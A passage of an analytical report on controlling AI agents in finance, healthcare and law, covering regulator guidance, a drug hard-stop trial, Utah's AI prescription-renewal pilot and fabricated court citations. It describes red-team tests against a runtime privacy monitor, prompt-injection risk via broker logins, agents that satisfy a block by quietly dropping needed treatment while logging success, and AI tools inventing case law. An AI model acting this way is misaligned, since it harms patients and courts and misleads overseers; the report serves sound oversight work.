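The paper describes one deployment and was written by the people who worked on it. The same-day figure does not show how many of the automated decisions were right. Because checking an applicant's identity moves no money, reconstruction probably looked more important relative to authorisation than it would be elsewhere. A lender can reopen a mistaken refusal once it understands what happened, but even a perfect record of a £400,000 transfer to a fraudster may not help recover the money.

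Guda and colleagues also prove, within a formal model, that checking the case record can establish whether the system met their five control requirements. That would be valuable to an auditor, but a record of the documents an agent received still can't show which of them the language model relied on.

A lender can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting the agent collect the facts and a fixed scorecard make the decision. If an applicant needs 620 points and gets 590, having lost 45 for missed payments and 20 for a short credit history, the lender can take its reasons directly from that calculation. Santander's gates produced useful explanations in a similar way, because software filled in each explanation from the numbers that had decided the case.

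The scorecard would still produce the wrong result if the agent supplied the wrong facts. A person could check the main facts against the original documents before a refusal goes out, which takes less time than reconsidering the whole application. Even with this check, the EU rules on automated decisions might still apply, because under the SCHUFA judgment the score itself can count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

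### Advice: why firms keep a reviewer

Advice firms have more reason to keep people in the process. Misra (2026) notes in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face* that US regulators are stressing advisers' duties to act in clients' interests and make required disclosures. Misra thinks human oversight of AI output is often the answer.

Fixed rules can test only part of the duty to recommend suitable investments. They are little help when a client loses her job a week after saying she was comfortable with risk. An agent might ask about her job and notice the change, but the firm still needs a way to check that the agent asked the right questions. The client may not discover a mistake for years, so the firm can't rely on complaints to reveal one in time.

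There is usually time to review a recommendation, and the possible loss can justify the cost. Suppose a review costs £50, a bad recommendation costs the client £5,000, and reviewers catch half of the bad ones. The review is worth paying for if more than 2% of recommendations are bad. But a reviewer who earns commission on the product is a poor safeguard. FINRA's *GenAI* warns that badly designed rewards could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. Such rewards can affect the person checking the agent in the same way.

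The strongest argument against compulsory review is that it keeps advice expensive. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, while about 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few people realise that they won't have the usual routes to compensation if one of these tools is wrong. If regulated advice costs too much, some people will use a chatbot with no qualified reviewer or regulated firm behind it.

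Firms could reduce the cost by reviewing less of the simple work. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Software can check a transfer of £2,000 to a better account in the customer's own name, at the same bank and with no withdrawal penalty, and the customer can reverse it. Giving up a guaranteed pension is usually permanent, and the pension's value to the client depends on their health, family and other income. A qualified person should read any recommendation to give one up, even if an agent wrote it.

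### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also keep people in charge of many money-laundering decisions, although software finds most of the cases. The software flags unusual payments, and investigators decide whether there is an innocent explanation. Some of this work suits fixed rules. If a payee's name, date of birth and passport number all match those of a person on a sanctions list, software can block the payment at once. If only the name matches, someone may have to check whether it is the same person.

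Most other alerts depend on suspicion, which the law treats as something a person has. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff at regulated firms must report internally if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to. Failing to report can be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A nominated officer then decides whether to send a report to the National Crime Agency. An agent can collect payment histories, trace who owns a company and draft the report, but it cannot take on the officer's legal duty.

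Customers can't help correct these decisions as they can with a loan refusal. Staff generally commit an offence if they reveal that they have reported someone and the disclosure could harm an investigation, so a customer may never learn of a report or get a chance to explain the payments. A launderer won't complain if the bank wrongly closes an alert either, so the bank has to find both kinds of mistake itself.

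That makes it risky to show investigators only the alerts that an agent considers serious. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts a month and the agent proposes closing 800 of them, including eight that the bank should have reported. If staff read only the other 200, they will miss all eight. A random check of 100 closed alerts would include one of the eight on average, and the bank would need to check about 250 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Investigators would still have to recognise that the alert should be reported, and the experiments on rare errors give little reason to expect that they would.

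### What US regulators ask for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has become more specific about AI agents within a year. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report mostly gave firms points to consider, including how to monitor an agent's access, where to put a person in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA also reminded firms that its existing rules apply to AI, including Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed system of supervision.

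The 2027 edition of FINRA's oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems and keeping them out of systems that trade, make payments or change customers' accounts. FINRA also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down, but none of these suggestions is a new rule.

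A broker that followed the suggestion could still use agents for research and drafting, but it would give up the savings from letting them finish the job.

According to the report, FINRA has also found criminals using brokers' stolen logins, which open every account the broker handles. An agent working through a broker's login could reach all of those accounts too, so a single successful prompt injection might affect all of the broker's clients. This is another reason to give agents narrow access.

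Banks have less detailed guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. According to Guda and colleagues, it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves them to banks' general risk management. A bank's conventional credit scorecard may therefore fall under the guidance while the agent that supplies its facts does not. The agent is still subject to other law, so if it reads the wrong credit file, Regulation B applies to the refusal letter. The OCC's separate advice to its examiners covers the amount of human oversight.

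### UK regulators and the duties of senior managers

The FCA is applying its existing rules to agents instead of writing a separate set. The Mills Review found that firms wanted the existing rules clarified rather than changed, and no firm argued for changing how the law holds senior managers accountable. But the FCA will examine which activities need its authorisation within three to six months of the review, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. That could matter to technology companies whose agents move from giving information to arranging loans or making payments.

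In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice based on its supervision of firms and on tests in its AI Lab. The examples should help firms apply the existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). They include a warning about relying too much on AI suppliers, O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). The examples are not new rules, but firms may have to take them seriously. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has found at more than 200 companies.

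The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November and sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu, a regulated firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls manage those risks in real time and under stress. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) adds that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

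A firm that relies on review alone would struggle to meet the expectation about stress. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 requests a day and normally sends 2% of them, or 1,000, to staff. If a market fall makes requests less routine and the share rises to 10%, the same staff have 5,000 cases to review. The firm needs to decide in advance which requests can wait, and have software hold them.

The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for what an AI agent does, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports, even if another company built the agent. Each senior manager at a UK bank has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must prove that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. A mistake by an agent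 is therefore not automatically a breach by the manager.

A case about ordinary software suggests what those steps might involve. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts afterwards. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly, which included getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case should concern the 81% of firms in the survey that rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about AI.

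To show they took reasonable steps, senior managers can keep evidence of who chose an agent's limits, whether anyone tried to get round them, how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and who has authority to switch the agent off. This evidence matters most when a bank gives an agent more freedom. Mills distinguishes between a person who approves each action that AI prepares and one who only monitors the results while AI acts within agreed limits. If a manager moves refunds from the first arrangement to the second and customers then lose money, the regulator is likely to ask what the manager knew at the time about the agent's error rate.

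## Healthcare: prescribing, records and clinical decisions

Hospitals tried hard stops on doctors' orders long before anyone considered them for AI agents. In a randomised trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010, software at two Philadelphia hospitals blocked orders for a dangerous combination of drugs. Prescribing changed sharply, but an ethics board ended the trial early because some patients had gone without drugs they needed.

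### A hard stop on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom's team randomly divided nearly 2,000 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners into two groups. When a clinician in the first group ordered one of these drugs for a patient already taking the other, the ordering system blocked the order and displayed an explanation. In the second group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was the hospital's usual practice.

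The block was only "nearly" hard because clinicians could bypass it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the on-screen option only seven times.

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, count a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 blocks and 13.5% of the 148 matching conflicts in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

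Four patients in the first group missed treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The blocks involved only 52 patients, so they disrupted treatment for one in 13. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said none of the four was harmed as a result. The same ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to withhold the block from the second group.

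The trial didn't establish whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers didn't count the bleeds it prevented. It does show how a correct rule can hurt a patient. The combination is dangerous, but some patients need the antibiotic urgently. The designers had provided an exception for them, but it worked only if a busy clinician read the message and made a phone call.

An AI agent would read the message every time, but it might respond badly. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline tests, agents usually recovered from a block by finding a permitted way to finish the task. A prescribing agent could do that by leaving out the antibiotic, and its log would show a completed task with no violations. A block on a treatment therefore needs a second rule that sends the case to a named clinician with a deadline.

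### Warnings that clinicians can dismiss

The usual alternative to a hard stop is a warning that the clinician can click past. The same team tested one for warfarin combined with any of a group of common painkillers, which also raises the risk of bleeding. Clinicians had to respond to the warning but could still place the order. They did not reorder the drug after 25% of these warnings, compared with 28% of the passive warnings already in use, so requiring a response made no measurable difference.

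*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians in earlier studies overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) reports that clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings that seem clinically unimportant.

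Many of those dismissals are sensible. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined more than 157,000 outpatient alerts and found that clinicians had overridden about 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate. If that rate held for all the overrides, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts. A hospital that turned every warning into a hard stop would prevent those mistakes but also block a similar number of orders that patients needed.

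Hard stops therefore suit drug combinations that are almost never right. For the rest, a hospital could show fewer trivial warnings so that the remaining ones deserve attention. This would be more urgent if an agent drafted orders faster than clinicians do now, because each draft could add warnings for a doctor to click through.

### Access to patient records

Hospitals routinely enforce limits on access to records. US privacy rules require them to control who can open electronic records and to log who does. A billing clerk's login may show what treatment a patient received but not the psychiatrist's notes. Doctors usually have much wider access, because nobody can predict which patients they will have to treat.

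Many systems add a "break the glass" step for sensitive records. The software opens the record only if the doctor gives a reason, and it flags the access for someone to check later. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can get in within seconds, which avoids the delays of the Philadelphia trial. This safeguard relies on the doctor having a career to lose if the reason is false. An agent has no career to lose, so a hospital would do better to let an agent request emergency access and have a person grant it.

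An agent shouldn't work through a doctor's login, for the same reason it shouldn't use a broker's. The hospital can give it a separate login that opens only the current patient's record. But an agent can use the same record for several purposes. It may need the patient's diagnosis to arrange treatment, while using that diagnosis to recruit the patient for a research project may require consent.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tested whether software can enforce that distinction. Its monitor, C-Trace, checks four GDPR principles: consent, use of data only for declared purposes, use of no more data than the purpose requires, and a person's right to have their data erased. One of the four test systems was a simulated medical agent whose declared purposes were treatment, research and billing.

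C-Trace labels every message and tool call with the kinds of data it contains, such as a date of birth or health information, and the purpose it serves. It compares these labels with the policy and with what happened earlier in the conversation. It can then forward the action, remove unnecessary data from it, or block it. C-Trace accepts consent only from the organisation's own consent system, so a patient's claim to have consented yesterday is not enough.

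The researchers sent the agent requests designed to make it break each rule. They had configured it not to refuse, so the first column of figures below shows what an obedient agent would do, not how often a normal one would break the rules. The second column shows the results with Presidio, a widely used tool that detects personal data in individual messages. The last two columns show how many of the actual violations C-Trace missed when the researchers randomly deleted some of its data labels.

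| Rule under attack | Succeeded with no monitor | Succeeded with Presidio | C-Trace missed, 10% of labels deleted | C-Trace missed, 25% of labels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50% | 46% | 10% | 28% |
| Declared purposes | 73% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Only necessary data | 85% | 46% | 2% | 13% |
| Erasure | 40% | 40% | 12% | 20% |

When every label was correct, C-Trace caught every attack and blocked no legitimate request. Presidio did little against three of the four kinds of attack because it keeps no record of earlier events, such as whether the patient had consented. The two zeros for declared purposes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers deleted only data labels and left the purpose labels intact.

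Rules from other industries may not transfer to medicine, because a medical agent can hardly work without health data, which an online shop's agent has little reason to handle. A cruder filter blocked any tool call containing certain sensitive data, including health data. On requests that looked suspicious but were legitimate, such as looking up a patient's chart a second time, it wrongly blocked 56% of the medical agent's conversations.

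The simulated policy is simpler than a real hospital's. European hospitals often don't rely on consent to use records for treatment, because the GDPR provides another legal basis for care, and they may have to keep records a patient wants erased. Kahani and colleagues note that a policy can include exceptions to erasure. None of the four rules checks whose record the agent opens, so the hospital would still need the separate login to keep the agent out of another patient's chart. Even with perfect labels, C-Trace can only establish that an agent is allowed to use a blood test for treatment, not that it has interpreted the result correctly.

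### When a clinician can check the reasoning

In the United States, who must check that conclusion depends partly on whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains the exemption.

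Exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. It must support a professional's decision or make recommendations to them. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

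Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a diabetes drug because a patient's kidneys are working less well. If it shows the doctor the blood test and the guideline, the doctor can check the reasoning, and the program may be exempt. An agent that changes the dose itself would not qualify, because it makes the decision instead of recommending one. Strictly limiting the doses it could choose would make it safer, but it still would not qualify, because the exemption depends on the doctor's ability to review the reasoning. The developer might then need the FDA's permission to sell it, which generally requires evidence that it is safe and effective.

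The FDA's revised guidance is more relaxed about software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is convenient for developers, but it gives doctors less to compare the recommendation with.

The exemption also depends on whether a doctor could check the reasoning, so a program can meet the fourth condition with a clear explanation that hardly anyone reads. Flawed advice can mislead even physicians trained to question it, as Qazi and colleagues' trial showed.

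### Utah moves from review to limits

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions rather than only advising a doctor. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term, requires monthly reports and lets the state end the arrangement at any time.

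A patient confirms their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions about their medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The service costs $4.

Several fixed limits apply throughout. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It can renew only about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Painkillers and ADHD drugs are also excluded, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first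 AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

Human review, by contrast, decreases in three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before the renewals are sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases.

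If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That assumes the doctors catch every error. If they catch half, the rate could be about 2.4%, or one patient in 42. Finding no serious errors in the next 1,000 renewals as well would lower that upper limit to about 0.5%, but those 1,000 patients would have received their drugs before anyone checked.

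#### What the early results show

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended it.

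The 97% agreement rate is biased upward, because only the cases in which the first doctor hesitated went to a second doctor, whose opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have sent a sample of approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

Doctors also judged 31% of the system's escalations on clinical grounds to be overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which it has an interest in doing. Unnecessary escalations are easy to count, but a renewal that harms someone months later is much harder to trace, so the state should also examine how any such change affects wrong approvals.

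Later figures are less encouraging. Journalists obtained Doctronic's reports to the state for January to September, and Nonalgorithmic relays their findings. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 renewals, two reviewing doctors both disagreed with the system on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed requests, that is more than 2% of them. The company says there have been no adverse events. But while doctors approve every renewal in advance, a lack of harm is evidence about the doctors and the system together, and can't show what would happen once doctors see only a sample.

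The small numbers also affect the timetable. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of drugs could have reached that total by September. The pilot was still in its first phase in August.

#### The dispute with the medical board

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

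The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for April, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can withdraw that review. The board's objection applies most strongly to the third phase, and the state's only response on that point was a promise that each phase would have to prove safe before the next began.

The most serious disagreement is about the data available to the system. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but not blood tests, diagnoses or doctors' notes. The memorandum gives the example of a patient on a common antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which affects whether they should keep taking it. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who make the same point about the automatic escalations: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does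 not see."

Utah's AI office considered requiring access to the patient's full record but only recommended that Doctronic encourage it. The office pointed out that Utah's pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation, and that about 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary-care provider. A requirement could exclude the people who most need the service. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

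These are good reasons to try the service, but the comparison with pharmacists has limits. A pharmacist can see and question the patient, and an emergency refill in Utah typically covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. It also relied again on the first phase's full review, which is temporary.

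The office proposed tighter limits on particular drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask patients about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a doctor. Patients would have to see a doctor after about 90 days, and the system could not release later supplies without current laboratory results on file.

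That last requirement is well designed because a missing result blocks the renewal. The questions about bleeding are weaker because they depend on patients noticing and reporting the signs. The proposals also show that the original list was less cautious than described. It was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the office now wanted laboratory results for several drugs on it.

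Responsibility is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But once a system renews prescriptions without a clinician's approval, a patient who is harmed has more need of a company that accepts liability.

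It is also uncertain whether the FDA should be involved. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The third phase would still be hard to fit within the exemption for decision support, since no professional would review most renewals.

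Utah expanded AI's role in October by authorising a system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Starting each new task with full review is sensible, but the state has yet to show that it can judge from the results when full review is no longer needed.

### Choosing which cases a doctor reads

In the third phase of the Utah pilot, doctors would review a random sample of renewals. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, instead tested using an AI system to decide how much human review each case received.

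The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and in the higher-risk cases the system also marked suspicious areas.

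Radiologists in the AI group did about 61,000 readings, 44% fewer than the roughly 110,000 in the standard group. They still found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0), and their false-alarm rate was almost the same (1.5%, compared with 1.4%).

Detecting more cancers is not always an improvement, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often ones that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a substantially worse result with AI, which is what it was designed to test.

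This is much stronger evidence for dividing the work than the invented payments example, because it comes from a randomised trial with real patients. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports moving human effort towards the riskiest cases but not removing it from the others. The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the second reader and how much from the marks on the images.

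The screening system only scores and marks images, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, so the system is not an agent. Screening programmes can also learn from their mistakes more easily than companies that renew prescriptions automatically, because a missed cancer is usually discovered later. If a patient bleeds six months after an automatic renewal, the hospital that treats them may never tell the company.

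Utah could still apply the principle by having doctors continue to approve every renewal of a blood thinner but review only a sample of renewals for cholesterol tablets. The extra work would be modest if few patients asked for the riskier drugs. Ranking patients by risk within each drug group would be harder. The Swedish system's developers could train and test it on large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes, while Doctronic has a few hundred completed renewals and little information about what happened to the patients afterwards.

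## Legal services: court filings, advice and confidentiality

Lawyers have more reason than bankers to rely on human review, because they mainly produce arguments. Software can check whether a payment exceeds a limit, but a brief is useful only if a judge finds its reasoning sound. A lawyer also has to sign the brief. In US federal courts, by signing, the lawyer certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it.

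Licensing rules also restrict who can do legal work. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice. England lets anyone give general legal advice but reserves some work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. An AI agent may draft a claim, but someone who could lose their licence must take responsibility for it.

### What a lawyer has to check

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how existing professional duties apply to generative AI. It is advisory, because each state makes its own binding rules. In October 2026 the legal software company Vaquill still treated it as current. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits, supervise the people who use it and correct false statements they make to a court. They may not charge a client for learning a tool they will use regularly.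 They must also get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users.

The ABA lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise hundreds of contracts need not read every contract if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Sampling suits repetitive work better than legal research, where each question may be new.

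In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. Penalties range from public criticism to contempt proceedings, and in the worst cases the court can refer a lawyer to the police.

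The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. It then published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances their argument. They cannot defend a false citation by saying they relied on AI.

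### How false citations reach a court

The judgment in *Ayinde* covered two cases. In the first, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre that had hired her did not check barristers' citations. The council's solicitor could not find the cases and wrote to the law centre, which replied, calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI. The High Court concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or been untruthful in her denial, and referred her to her regulator.

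The second was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The client did legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor copied the results into a witness statement without checking them. According to the solicitor's lawyer, a barrister who saw the documents advised against the application but did not point out that the authorities were fake. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge deciding the application.

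Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of similar cases. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025, and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave a count of 1,545 on 4 June 2026. According to Vaquill, the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The count has grown by about five cases a day since June.

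These figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI research. They also overstate the number of mistakes by lawyers, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes people who represent themselves. However, the database generally counts a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it omits false citations that no court noticed.

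#### The Pinsent Masons letters

In one English case, supervision failed twice on the same point. In March 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons applied to the High Court for a block transfer, which moves a group of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. Courts usually grant these without a hearing. The court asked whether it had the power to release a liquidator as part of such an application, a question the law had not settled, according to SCC Online.

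A junior lawyer researched a point of insolvency law with an AI tool the firm was piloting, according to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*. The tool produced false text for Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, and the firm included it in a letter to the court on 30 March. The judge was surprised to learn of a clear rule on an unsettled question. The court searched the rules for the quoted words and could not find them.

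The judge then raised the problem with the firm. Its reply of 14 April was also wrong, and the junior lawyer had again used AI to write it. Canadian Lawyer's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* reports that a solicitor and a partner had failed to check the junior lawyer's work.

The judge in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) found that Pinsent Masons had misled the court twice. The Law Society Gazette reports that the junior lawyer had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" to the AI tool. The judge intended the ruling as a "public admonishment" of the firm and the senior lawyers. The firm apologised and referred itself to the SRA.

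The second letter is more worrying than the first. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more defects just after they had seen the agent fail, but at Pinsent Masons nobody properly checked the reply even after a direct warning from a judge.

#### A firm with rules and training

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, had the safeguards that regulators recommend. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm had a separate process for reviewing citations. In April 2026 it still had to apologise to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI errors in a motion. The review had missed those errors, along with others that seem to have been human, and the opposing lawyers found them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

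The firm had built-in enforcement for its training, since a lawyer who skipped the modules got no access. But it relied on people to follow its AI policy and check the citations, and both safeguards failed.

### What software could have caught

In all four cases, someone outside the legal team found the problem, usually by looking up a reference. Software can look up every citation before a filing leaves the firm. Using the SRA's list, it can test whether a case is genuine and has a verifiable citation, but a person usually has to judge whether the case is relevant and advances the argument.

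| Question | Can fixed software answer it? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes, if the database is complete | The reference number is real but belongs to another case |
| Does the quotation match? | Yes, if the full text is available | The words are genuine but misleading out of context |
| Will the filing meet the deadline? | Yes, if the dates are right | The parties disagree about when the time began |
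| Does the case support the argument? | No | A real case decides a different point |
| Has the lawyer left out an important case? | No | Nothing in the draft refers to it |

The check in the first row has to compare the case name as well as the reference number. One of the barrister's fake housing cases had a genuine reference number, which belonged to a judgment about a charity's business rates, so a program that checked only the number would have passed it.

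The software should also fetch the judgment itself rather than accept a copy from the lawyer or the agent, because that copy could be fabricated. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited, which ChatGPT had fabricated. He asked ChatGPT for them and gave the court the text it generated.

The Qatar case gives a rough idea of how much such a check would find. A judge's assistant went through 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases (40%) did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words attributed to them or did not support the argument. A search for each case would have missed these errors, but finding even one invented case would have been reason enough to stop the filing and read all the others.

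A firm could therefore set its filing system to hold any document with a citation that the software cannot match. The system would hold some documents whose citations are genuine, since a database may lack an old or unreported judgment. A lawyer could release those by finding the case in another official source. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, Pelaikan, but a firm that buys any such product should plant false citations to measure how often it misses them. Even if a checker caught all of 100 planted fakes, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

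Checking that a case supports an argument is harder, even for specialised research tools. Many of these tools retrieve documents from a legal database and have a language model write an answer from them, which makes wholly invented cases less likely. Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

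If a brief relied on ten such answers and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 84% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher rate. The researchers tested tools from 2024 and included some deliberately difficult questions, so current tools may do much better on ordinary work. The type of error matters more than the exact rate, because a citation checker would not flag a real case that the tool had misread.

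Courts have begun to write citation checks into their rules. UNC Law Library reports that in 2026 one US state introduced a requirement to verify that the authorities in court filings "exist and are accurately cited". Software can do most of this checking, which leaves lawyers more time to read the cases.

### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, which recovers debts of up to £10,000 in England, combines fixed rules, client approval and checks by lawyers. In spring 2025 it became the first firm the SRA authorised to provide legal services purely through AI. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening court action.

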